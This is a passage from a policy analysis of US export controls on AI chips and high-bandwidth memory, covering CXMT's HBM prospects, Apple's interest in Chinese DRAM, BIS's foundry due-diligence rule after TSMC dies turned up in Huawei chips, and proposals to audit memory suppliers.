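For 2027, the same calculation is less reassuring to supporters of the ban. If CXMT does move 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, a 25 percent yield would be enough for almost a million AI chips a year. The chips would have slower memory than Nvidia's, but Huawei's 910C already uses older HBM. The number of wafers CXMT can process and stack may therefore matter more than whether its yield catches up with SK Hynix's.

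### Which machines the rules cover

The December 2024 rules created eight new categories of controlled goods and revised eight others, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington. These categories cover HBM, chipmaking machines, and related software and technology. The rules' effect differs greatly across the steps of memory production. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) compares the restricted tools with what Chinese companies can make.

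| Step | What the controls cover | What CXMT can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, which prints the circuit pattern | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines | Older DUV machines, including imported ones |
| Etching, which cuts holes for memory cells and vertical connections | Advanced etching machines | Chinese machines from AMEC and Naura |
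| Bonding, which joins the layers of a stack | No control on the machines used for HBM | Foreign or Chinese machines |
| Measurement and inspection | Some test and inspection machines | Machines outside the controlled categories |

Lithography is the hardest of these to replace. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than DUV light, so it can print finer patterns in one step. A factory can print a fine pattern with DUV in several passes, but this takes longer and causes more defects. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, which cost about $400 million each, and ChinaTalk does not expect a working Chinese version before 2030.

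Chinese toolmakers are much closer in etching. Zakaria reports that the vertical connections in HBM are 3 to 5 micrometres wide, while AMEC advertises a machine that can etch 1-micrometre holes. He cautions that Chinese companies may exaggerate their specifications. China still supplies only about 15 percent of its own needs for advanced etching and 5 to 10 percent for deposition, which adds thin layers of material.

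AI Frontiers calls for new controls on hybrid bonding, which joins dies without the usual solder bumps, so more dies fit within a stack's height limit. It also calls for restrictions on tools that measure how well layers line up and tools that use plasma to separate dies from a wafer. These controls would affect future generations of HBM more than the HBM3E that CXMT is trying to make now.

### Exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands

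For chipmaking machines made abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two versions of the foreign direct product rule in December 2024. An exporter has to work through three questions:

- Does the machine depend on American technology? It is enough for the machine to contain one chip made with American tools. BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip meets this test, so nearly every modern machine does.
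- What is the machine, and who will use it? One rule covers specified advanced machines going to China. The other covers a wider range of machines, but only if the transaction involves a company with a special mark, called Footnote 5, on the Entity List.
- Where is the exporter? BIS exempts most shipments from a list of allied countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands.

A machine that Tokyo Electron ships to China from Japan therefore generally needs no American licence, even if it contains many chips made with American tools. A similar machine shipped from South Korea, which is not on the list, could need one. BIS justified the exemption by saying that governments on the list can control important machines themselves.

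The Netherlands and Japan have not copied every American restriction. AI Frontiers reports that informal agreements still allow Dutch and Japanese companies to sell older DUV machines to China. Japanese law also gives the government less power to block sales to a particular company, so Japan could not easily single out CXMT.

The rules also do little about machines that Chinese companies already own. BIS does not require a new licence to move a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the factory the exporter originally intended it for. One analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

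### Why CXMT is not on the Entity List

BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List in December 2024 but left out CXMT, so the wider of the two rules does not apply to it. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45 percent of its revenue in China. In May 2025 BIS was reportedly considering adding CXMT again, but it seems to have shelved the idea because of trade talks with Beijing.

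CXMT is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, which restricts the department's own dealings with the companies on it. An update posted in February 2026 left out CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of flash storage, but it never took effect because unnamed government bodies asked for it to be withdrawn, according to S&P Global. A later update, which a group of senators cited in August, includes both companies. CXMT then sued the Pentagon to be removed from the list (AppleInsider's *Potential Apple RAM supplier CXMT sues feds* (2026)).

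In July 2026 John Moolenaar and George Whitesides, of the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to speed up a review of whether to add CXMT to the Entity List. As of mid-August the department had not added the company. Adding CXMT with a Footnote 5 designation would bring more foreign machines under American export controls, but exemptions for allied countries would still cover most machines from Japan and the Netherlands. AI Frontiers therefore proposes persuading Japan to change its law or, as a last resort, ending Japan's exemption. It also proposes that the Netherlands stop ASML from servicing machines already in China, which would affect equipment CXMT has stockpiled.

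Congress may act first through the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking machines that senators agreed to attach to the defence bill.

### How far CXMT can go without EUV

DRAM makers label their manufacturing processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, from older to newer. CXMT was using 1z in late 2025, while its three larger competitors were shipping 1γ. Zakaria judged that 1z is good enough for memory up to HBM3. That is consistent with CXMT's new product, which is named HBM3E but performs more like HBM3.

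Micron's history suggests how much further CXMT could go. Micron used DUV machines through 1β, and at 1γ it used EUV for only one layer. Zakaria therefore expects CXMT to be able to reach 1β and make a basic form of HBM4. He thinks CXMT would probably stall at 1γ, which would make HBM4E, the next generation, very difficult.

The base die under the stack is a second obstacle at about the same point. The best HBM4 has a base die made with an advanced logic process, and China's leading foundry, SMIC, has struggled to get reasonable yields beyond the 7-nanometre generation. CXMT could use a DRAM process instead, as Micron did for its HBM4, but Zakaria estimates that this would reduce bandwidth by about 10 percent. It could also use an older 12-nanometre logic process.

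Neither obstacle explains CXMT's trouble with HBM3 and HBM3E, which Zakaria attributes to problems that export controls do not cause. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's batch bonding method, in which thin dies can warp and the gaps between them need a special filling compound. SK Hynix developed its compound over several years with the Japanese company Namics, which supplies it exclusively. CXMT has also struggled to introduce a new type of transistor gate that makes DRAM faster and reduces leakage. It can probably solve both problems with time and practice.

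CXMT's low yield is therefore weak evidence that machine controls are working. The controls are likely to have more effect in a few years, when CXMT needs finer circuits and has to replace or add to its stockpiled machines.

### Does the ban delay China or give its makers a market?

Supporters of the ban argue that it delays China by years. Critics answer that it gives Chinese memory makers customers they could not otherwise win, and therefore a reason to invest.

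Events since 2024 support the claim of delay, at least for the first two years. According to Reuters' sources, Chinese designers still could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output in October 2026, and some had turned to unofficial channels. Cambricon's latest sales had missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Without the ban, these companies would still have faced the worldwide shortage, but they could have competed openly for foreign memory.

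There is also good evidence that the ban has created a protected market. CXMT's HBM3E is slower than SK Hynix's and will probably cost more, so few designers would choose it if they could freely buy both. ChinaTalk estimates that CXMT would need a yield of about 60 percent for HBM to be more profitable than ordinary DRAM. Starting production at a yield of 20 to 30 percent makes little commercial sense at normal prices.

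The high price of HBM in China changes the calculation. Revenue from a wafer is roughly proportional to yield multiplied by price, so

break-even yield ≈ 60% ÷ (Chinese price ÷ normal price)

If Chinese customers pay three times the normal price, CXMT breaks even at a yield of about 20 percent. This ignores the cost of stacking and assumes that ChinaTalk's estimate uses normal prices. Pressure from Beijing may also have influenced CXMT. But the ban raises the price of HBM in China, which makes poor yields easier to tolerate.

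The two claims can both be true, and their relative importance depends on how much of CXMT's HBM exists because of the ban:

net loss of stacks = imports prevented − extra domestic production caused by the ban

Suppose the ban prevents imports of 13 million stacks a year and CXMT makes 11 million, roughly its output at a yield of 25 percent in the table above. China loses 13 million stacks if CXMT would have made all of its 11 million without the ban, but only 2 million if it would have made none of them. At a yield of 70 percent, CXMT could make more than 31 million. If the ban caused all of that production, China would have more HBM than without the ban, though of an older type.

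The true share is probably between these extremes. China wanted its own chip industry long before the memory ban, as BIS acknowledged in the 2024 rule, and Beijing would have supported some HBM production in any case. But the ban probably brought CXMT's HBM3E into production earlier, when its yield was still low. Several kinds of evidence could narrow the range:

- CXMT's investment plans from before 2024. If it had already planned to use 20 percent of its wafers for HBM, the ban caused little of the production.
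- The causes of its failed stacks. Faults in bonding should decline with experience, while faults that come from using DUV for very fine patterns would show that machine controls matter.
- Its growth after 2027. If CXMT keeps expanding once its stockpile of foreign equipment is in use, Chinese machines are replacing foreign ones.
- The response to any relaxation of the ban. If Chinese designers cancelled orders with CXMT as soon as they could buy from Samsung, CXMT's market would have depended on the ban.

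For now, the case for delay is stronger, because China has had almost two years to replace foreign HBM and has not done so in volume. The critics' argument will become more important if CXMT reaches mass production in 2027. Their argument applies mainly to banning memory while leaving gaps in the controls on machines, because a memory ban raises the reward for making HBM in China and only machine controls make it harder for CXMT to produce it.

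### Why Apple wants Chinese memory

The shortage of ordinary DRAM has given American companies a reason to buy from CXMT. After raising its prices in June 2026, Apple reportedly sought Washington's approval to buy CXMT's memory (Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*; Qi, 2026, *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips*; both citing the Financial Times). Apple did not legally need approval, but it wanted an assurance that the government would not add CXMT to the Entity List.

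By August Apple was testing CXMT memory in iPhones and MacBooks and asking the White House to accept its use in devices sold in China, according to iClarified's *Apple Tests CXMT Memory for iPhones and MacBooks Amid Supply Crunch* (2026). HP, Asus and Acer were already shipping small volumes of it in a few laptops sold outside the United States (TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*).

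Micron urged the administration to reject Apple's plan, which also covered YMTC (iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026)). Micron has a commercial interest, since a new supplier would weaken its power to raise prices. Industry experts raised a broader concern that the United States could become dependent on Chinese suppliers (The Wire China's *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer?* (2026)).

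### Could these sales pay for HBM?

CXMT needs outside money to expand. It planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion) by selling shares in Shanghai, even though its revenue had almost doubled. Profit from ordinary DRAM can pay for new factories and HBM research. Ordinary DRAM and HBM also both start with DRAM dies, so experience with one helps with the other. ChinaTalk adds that Apple's engineers would help CXMT meet strict heat and reliability requirements, but expects the benefit to be modest because large Chinese customers already push CXMT to improve.

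While CXMT is sold out, it gains from an Apple order only the difference between Apple's price and what another buyer would have paid. If Apple pays $110 for memory that Lenovo would have bought for $100, CXMT gains $10, and Lenovo has to find memory elsewhere. The gain would be larger after the shortage, when an Apple order could use factory capacity that would otherwise be idle.

For the same reason, Apple's purchases would add little to the world's supply. ChinaTalk calculates that access to CXMT could add about 25 percent to the ordinary DRAM available from the three largest makers, but Chinese customers already buy that memory. It expects the main benefit to be bargaining power, because a customer that has approved CXMT's memory can press Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for better terms. It roughly estimates that this could reduce price increases by 5 to 15 percent.

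More demand for ordinary DRAM could reduce Chinese HBM production in the short run. ChinaTalk suggests that CXMT might cut HBM's share of its wafers from 20 to 15 percent, or by 15,000 wafers a month. At a yield of 25 percent, those wafers would produce about 2.8 million HBM stacks a year, enough for about 250,000 AI chips after packaging losses. The effect could reverse once CXMT used the additional profit to build more capacity, and Beijing could order it to keep making HBM.

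### Limited purchases and a possible ban

One compromise would let American companies use Chinese memory only in products they sell in China. Apple could then save its Korean and American memory for phones sold elsewhere, and American customers would not come to depend on CXMT. But CXMT would earn the same profit wherever the iPhones were sold, so the compromise would not address the concern that those profits would finance HBM. ChinaTalk supports purchases for the Chinese market but argues that wider access, with the option of closing the market later, would be better.

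Moolenaar and Whitesides oppose any such opening. They argue that every purchase would subsidise the Chinese military's development of memory technology and that cheap, state-supported chips could damage Western manufacturers. But the purchase ban they recommend covers AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure, so it would not clearly stop Apple from putting CXMT's memory in iPhones. In August a group of senators wrote to Apple urging it not to buy from either Chinese company, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

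Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 14 August that the administration was "not in favor" of Apple buying Chinese memory, and that he had told the company so. But he had no rule to stop it, according to *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). An American company needs a licence to share product information with CXMT or YMTC, which it would have to do to order a customised part, but it does not need one to buy standard memory. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said that the company customises memory very little. The distinction may be less clear in practice if Apple's engineers have to help CXMT meet Apple's standards.

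Adding a Chinese memory maker to the Entity List would not by itself stop American companies from buying its chips, because the list restricts what companies may send to a listed firm. YMTC is already on the list, and Apple can still buy its standard products. According to Zuhair's *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory*, the government has proposed a separate rule that could keep Chinese memory out of products bought by the government. As of early December, there appeared to be no general ban on commercial purchases. In November, Williams's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2026) still described American companies as weighing their immediate need for DRAM against the longer-term risks.

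## Checks by chip foundries on whom they make processors for

Huawei's AI chips need advanced logic dies as well as memory. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made millions of dies that ended up in Huawei's chips, although American rules had barred it from supplying Huawei since 2020. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule that makes foundries responsible for checking what they produce and for whom.

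### TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's latest AI chip, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions, which may be true of orders it placed itself. But the Commerce Department began investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Cao's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (2025) reports that Sophgo's die matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TechInsights later also found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)).

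PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion* repeats two estimates of the number of dies, more than 2 million and nearly 3 million. The 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for between 1 million and 1.5 million chips before packaging losses. The 13 million memory stacks that Chinese companies had stockpiled were enough for a similar number of chips, about 1.6 million. Each stockpile would have been much less useful to Huawei without the other.

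In an August 2026 letter to BIS, Representative John Moolenaar put the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million, citing SemiAnalysis (House Select Committee on China (2026)). Export law allows a fine of up to twice the value of an unauthorised sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. Twice Moolenaar's figure is consistent with the $1 billion or more that Reuters' sources mentioned in April 2025. BIS fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 (Claims Journal (2025)). Sixteen months after the Reuters report, Moolenaar still described the TSMC penalty as "potential".

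### What a foundry must presume

Before 2025, a foundry could usually rely on its customer's description of a chip unless it noticed a warning sign, such as a product with both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that this approach was inadequate because customers could misstate what a chip can do and some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the performance limits.

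The foundry rule reverses the burden of proof. It covers logic dies made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced. When a foundry or packaging company exports one, it must presume that the die is a controlled data-centre chip and follow the licensing rules for such chips. There are three ways to overcome this presumption:

- The US government has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies for a temporary status called "authorised".
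- The foundry packages the die itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list makes the same attestation.

If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS chose these tests because suppliers can check them. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it and the packaging company can together work out the number of transistors. The foundry may not be able to check performance, because contracts can forbid it from analysing a customer's design files. Performance is also hard to judge from those files.

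### A die that passes and a die that fails

The rule estimates the number of transistors from the size of the die:

transistor count = transistors that the process can fit per square millimetre × area of the die

The counts for all the dies in a package are then added together. Suppose a designer that is neither approved nor authorised orders a die of 250 square millimetres, made with a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre. The H200's die has a similar density, about 98 million. Each of the designer's dies counts as

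100 million × 250 = 25 billion transistors

| Finished package | Who packages it | Transistor count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die | TSMC in Taiwan | 25 billion | Passes |
| Two dies | TSMC in Taiwan | 50 billion | Fails |
| One die | A company not on the BIS list | 25 billion, but nobody the rule trusts can confirm it | Fails |

The products in the first two rows use identical dies, so a foundry that ships bare dies cannot tell from the die alone whether the final product will pass. The rule therefore depends heavily on who does the packaging. The foundry has to treat a die that fails as an AI chip, even though it may not be one.

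The transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. The H200 reaches a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840 with 80 billion transistors. At the same ratio, a chip with 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the control threshold of 4,800, although BIS considers a package below the transistor limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Passing the test removes the presumption, but a foundry that knows a chip exceeds the performance limits must still treat it as controlled.

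The limit also becomes stricter as manufacturing improves. A die can cover just under 300 square millimetres at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, but only half that at 200 million. The higher limits for packages without HBM partly make up for this.

### Approved companies and quarterly reports

Because most advanced dies are not for AI, the rule would be unworkable without broad exemptions. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Tesla, and 24 packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Amkor. Other companies can apply, and officials examine their ownership, export compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China are not eligible.

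Authorised status covers designers that BIS has not yet vetted. They must be based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information for BIS. Every three months, the foundry reports each designer's name, address and contact person, and the products and quantities sold. It also completes a questionnaire on whether the company is genuine, whether any party to the sale is on a government screening list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a buyer that seems to be overpaying. The foundry must investigate any worrying answer before it goes ahead.

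BIS gave this duty to foundries because the few that can make such chips serve many more designers, so they can report on most of the market. A foundry stops reporting on a designer once BIS approves that designer, but it still has to check its customers.

BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed stricter conditions for authorised status from 13 April to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications. After that, a designer will have authorised status only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application.

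### Doubts about whether the rule applied

In May 2025, less than four months after foundries had to start complying with the foundry rule, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The foundry rule sets out when suppliers should presume that a die is such a chip, but the presumption has little effect if exporting the chip does not require a licence.

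Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in July 2026 that the decision had removed the foundry rule's licence requirement (Senate Banking Committee (2026)). Moolenaar called the position ambiguous and asked BIS to confirm that the rule still applied. The January text supports Warren's reading, because its licence requirement refers to the section of the regulations that the AI Diffusion Rule had extended worldwide. Older rules still required a licence for sales to China, so the gap concerned dies going to designers in other countries.

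It is less clear whether the gap did any harm. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule. Warren cited a Politico report suggesting that some advanced chips might be reaching Beijing, but neither letter identifies a specific case. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would break American controls. According to Warren, he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. The Commerce Department and TSMC did not respond to questions from Alper, who reported on Moolenaar's letter for Reuters.

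### The November 2026 changes

BIS revised the foundry rule in November, in the same regulation that restricts data centres serving Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. It adds a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies. According to Morrison Foerster, it also restores the earlier requirements for three groups of countries that include China.

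Designers in any of these countries, or owned by a company based in one, can no longer use the transistor tests, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026). They need approved or authorised status instead. BIS does not give either status to Chinese-owned companies, so they appear to need a licence for any advanced die, even one for a phone. A designer in Singapore with no Chinese owner can still apply for approval.

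The new rule therefore closes the main gap for the countries BIS is most worried about. But its summary does not mention the separate worldwide requirement for foundries that Moolenaar had suggested. If the rule has no such requirement, the presumption will have little force when a designer is based in a country that can receive AI chips without a licence and hides its Chinese ownership. The foundry would still break the rules if it knew about the owner, but it would no longer have to presume that a licence was needed.

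### What a foundry knows and a memory maker does not

A logic die is made to one customer's design. Even without opening the design files, the foundry knows the die's size, the manufacturing process and how many dies the customer wants. A large order for big dies from a little-known company is a reason to ask questions. HBM, by contrast, is usually a standard part, so the same stack can go into chips from several designers.

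| | Foundry making a logic die | Memory maker selling standard HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Likely use | Can estimate from size and transistor count | Almost certainly an AI chip, but the stack does not show which one |
| Direct customer | Knows | Knows |
| Finished package | Knows if it does the packaging | Does not know unless the customer or packager provides the information |
| Final user | Often does not know | Often does not know |

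This difference helps explain why BIS wrote such different rules. BIS could restrict HBM without asking what each stack was for, because nearly all of it goes into AI chips. But BIS needs information about the design, the package and the customer to tell AI dies from other advanced dies, and the foundry is best placed to provide it.

A unique die is also easier to trace after a sale. Investigators could match the die in the Ascend 910B to Sophgo's order by its design. TechInsights could tell who made the memory in the 910C, but investigators can't trace a standard memory stack to its buyer from its design alone. They would need other evidence, such as serial numbers or sales records.

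Memory makers learn something about a chip when its designer approves their memory for it, and they will learn more as memory becomes more customised. They also learn about chips through the 2024 memory rule's exception for older HBM, which requires Chinese-owned packagers to return the finished chips to them.

Both suppliers depend on what others tell them about the final user. TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips will not reach China, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*. A foundry that is required to ask more questions is more likely to find out who the final user is, but it cannot follow a die through every later sale.

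### Objections to the foundry rule

The approved list favours large, established companies. A new designer has no record of buying advanced chips, which is one of the factors officials considered when they drew up the list. Small designers without approval relied on the transistor tests, according to ETNews, which warns that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies could lose business because of the November changes. The paperwork seems modest, since BIS's estimates for its April extension imply about 19 hours for each newly approved designer. Waiting for a decision could be a much bigger burden, because a start-up that misses its production slot may have to wait months for another. BIS has needed extra processing time, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

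Another objection is that the rule relies on companies that profit from the orders they are supposed to question. The fine is meant to counter this, but its effect depends on how likely a foundry thinks punishment is. Suppose a foundry earns a 50 percent profit on an improper order and the fine is twice the order's value. The expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of paying it is above 25 percent. BIS weakens this deterrent if it leaves the best-known case unresolved for years. TSMC also has other reasons to be careful because it depends on American customers and equipment. It would have little reason to risk that business for $500 million of orders if it knew where the dies were going.

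An honest foundry can still be wrong about whom it is making chips for, and this is the harder problem. The rule helps by requiring evidence from a packager as well as the designer. The packager knows what is in the package, but it may know no more than the foundry about the company that will eventually use the chip. Congress is considering further reporting duties for suppliers, but more reports will help only if BIS has the staff to check them.

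The rule also came too late to affect the dies Huawei already had. Foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025, three months after TechInsights' discovery, and TSMC had already cut off the customer by then. Logic dies can be stored, and TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in Huawei's chips in October 2025. The rule can limit how many more dies Huawei obtains from abroad, though SMIC's production in China reduces the effect. SemiAnalysis expected memory to limit Huawei's output more than logic dies, so blocking further dies may have made little difference to how many chips Huawei could finish in 2026.

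## Proposals to oversee component suppliers directly

Under the foundry rule, TSMC reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on customers that BIS has not yet vetted. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have no comparable reporting duty for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although nearly every stack they sell goes into an AI chip. Several proposals would give governments more information about these suppliers, or some control over what they sell and to whom.

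### From reporting to refusal

Oversight of suppliers could take four forms, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the supplier would have to do | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell the government how much it makes and who buys it | Quarterly foundry reports |
| Evidence in licence reviews | Answer questions about a particular export application | None, though BIS may check an applicant's claims by any method |
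| Approval | Get permission before committing a large quantity to one buyer | A filing duty in the repealed AI Diffusion Rule |
| Denial | Refuse certain buyers altogether | The 2024 ban on selling HBM to China |

Reporting would not change who receives memory, but the other three forms of oversight depend on the information it provides. Neither the GAIN AI Act nor the AI OVERWATCH Act would require approval of memory sales.

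The nearest precedent for approval concerns finished chips, and BIS never enforced it. For certain shipments, the AI Diffusion Rule required exporters to get the buyer's promise not to pass the chips on outside a group of allied countries. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the exporter also had to send BIS this promise in advance if the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeded 253 million, equivalent to about 16,000 H200s.

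The same threshold would work badly for memory. Those H200s contain 96,000 stacks, while Nvidia's Blackwell backlog at the end of 2025 needed about 29 million, roughly 300 times as many. BIS would have to either review hundreds of routine orders or exempt trusted designers, as its foundry rule does. With that exemption, BIS could stop a large sale to an unfamiliar buyer, but it couldn't stop Nvidia from buying memory that Google needed.

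### Questions for TSMC and the memory makers

The most detailed proposal for using suppliers' evidence in licence reviews is an appendix to IFP's March 2026 study of H200 exports. It lists questions for the exporter and marks the ones that only suppliers can answer.

| Who answers | What BIS would ask |
|---|---|
| Nvidia or AMD | How many of the chips are in stock or in production? How do delivery times compare with the past 24 months? What price are Chinese customers paying, and would Americans buy at that price? |
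| TSMC | How full are the production lines and the packaging lines for this chip? Would other American customers take the capacity if the exporter did not? Would their deliveries be late? Would the order delay the conversion of older lines to 3-nanometre production? |
| Memory makers | Have you committed all your output of this type of HBM for the next 12 months? What share of customers' demand can you meet? |

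BIS would weigh the answers together and would not need every one to point to diversion. IFP also suggests that BIS consider treating missing information as a reason to refuse. This would give Nvidia an incentive to persuade its suppliers to answer, which matters because the suppliers are not applying for anything themselves.

The questions for memory makers need revision. A maker could truthfully answer that it has 8-high HBM3E to spare because American buyers have moved on to taller stacks and HBM4, even if the DRAM wafers used for all of these products are sold out. BIS should also ask about wafers and the equipment for making vertical connections. "Share of demand" is a weak measure because buyers who expect rationing order more than they need. Signed contracts and deposits would be better evidence.

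IFP addressed its question about who else would use the capacity to TSMC. Memory makers should answer it too. A maker that lost an H200 order might sell the memory to a data centre in Europe or use the wafers to make DRAM for phones, and neither would benefit an American AI company.

### The argument for counting hardware

The general idea predates the memory shortage. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can govern AI more effectively through hardware than through data or algorithms, because officials can detect and count chips, deny them to particular users, and deal with very few manufacturers. Algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. Their ideas included an international registry of AI chips, and they warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

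The same reasoning applies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and officials would have to deal with only three large makers. A count of HBM stacks would also cover every chip design that uses them, including Google's and Amazon's. Records of finished-chip sales largely omit those two companies' chips because both install most of them in their own data centres. A new designer would appear in the count as soon as it bought memory.

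Some proposals for international AI agreements would also count chips from the factory onwards. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft treaty, inspectors would monitor chip production and its key inputs, and follow new AI chips to declared data centres. Governments would have to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Seven B200s, with 56 memory stacks, have about that much computing power, so inspectors could not rely on memory records alone and would have to track individual chips.

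### Why the H20 got through

Nvidia's H20 is the best evidence that a designer can build a useful chip just below a limit. At 16 bits it performs about 148 trillion operations per second, 15 percent as many as the H100. Its TPP is therefore

148 × 16 = 2,368

or about half the main threshold of 4,800. But its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. For a model that fits in its memory, the H20 can write text for a single user about 20 percent faster than the chip it replaced.

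How much computing power China gained depends heavily on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States required a licence in April 2025. It counts them as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on 8-bit arithmetic. Each H20 counts as 15 percent of an H100, so this total represents nearly 1.5 million chips. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips were equivalent to about 1.75 million H100s, eight times as many.

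When Nvidia prepared to resume H20 sales in July 2025, Representative John Moolenaar argued that Americans should compare the H20 with the chips Chinese companies could make in quantity. He wrote that the H20 was far ahead of those chips, particularly in memory (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). BIS had estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 advanced chips that year.

A limit on memory would have left Nvidia less room to redesign its chips. Nvidia could remove arithmetic units and still sell a chip that runs models well, but it could not do the same with HBM. An H20 and an H200 each have six HBM stacks, so a limit counted in stacks would treat them equally. The 2024 ban on HBM sales did not restrict Nvidia in this way because it did not cover memory inside finished processors.

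The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also close such gaps without involving memory makers. Its January 2026 policy limits chips' memory bandwidth as well as their total processing performance (TPP). Moolenaar proposed a limit that would stay slightly above the performance of current Chinese chips. It would rise as Chinese chips improved, but officials would still have to choose which aspects of performance to measure, and designers could improve the others.

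### An audit of 30 million stacks

A count of components is useful only if it is accurate. Suppose memory makers produce 30 million stacks in a year and a regulator knows the total only to within 10 percent. The regulator then cannot account for

30 million × 10% = 3 million stacks

which is enough for 375,000 chips with eight stacks each. If they were B200s, they would do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 850,000 H100s. Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is smaller, at 660,000.

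An outsider's estimate of HBM supply could realistically be off by 10 percent. Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market each quarter by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. If a maker earned $6 billion and its share is estimated at 60 percent, the estimated total is $10 billion, but if its true share was 55 percent, the total was $10.9 billion. Makers do not consistently publish their HBM revenue, and researchers also have to assume prices to convert revenue into a number of stacks. Packaging is not a much better check, since analysts' figures for TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month.

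Supplier records would replace these estimates with a stocktake:

missing stacks = opening stock + stacks made − stacks in finished chips − scrapped stacks − closing stock

Here is an invented example, in millions:

1.0 + 30.0 − 27.0 − 2.7 − 1.2 = 0.1

The gap is now 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 chips. The records could be useful without being perfect. BIS's exception for older HBM allows up to 100 missing stacks in a shipment of 10,000, or 1 percent. The same tolerance here would leave 300,000 stacks, enough for 37,500 chips, in doubt.

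Most of the improvement comes from the scrap record. Without it, the gap would be 2.8 million stacks, almost as large as the original uncertainty. The memory maker does not have this record, because packaging failures happen at TSMC or another packager. An auditor would need records from both companies and would have to check some of the scrap in person.

A stocktake would provide a reliable total of finished chips. If the records showed 3.4 million and inspectors could find only 3.2 million in warehouses and data centres, they would know that 200,000 were missing. But even a perfect stocktake would not by itself detect a smuggled finished chip, because the chip's memory would be recorded as properly used.

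### What suppliers cannot see or control

Most of the suppliers are foreign. BIS can require licences for their exports through the foreign direct product rule, but checking production records inside a South Korean or Taiwanese factory would require the host government's cooperation. The suppliers being foreign is a strong objection to approving allocations, because American officials would then decide which customers a South Korean company could serve, even when neither the buyer nor the seller was American. The objection is weaker for reporting, since TSMC already files reports and Samsung accepted the 2024 memory ban with little protest.

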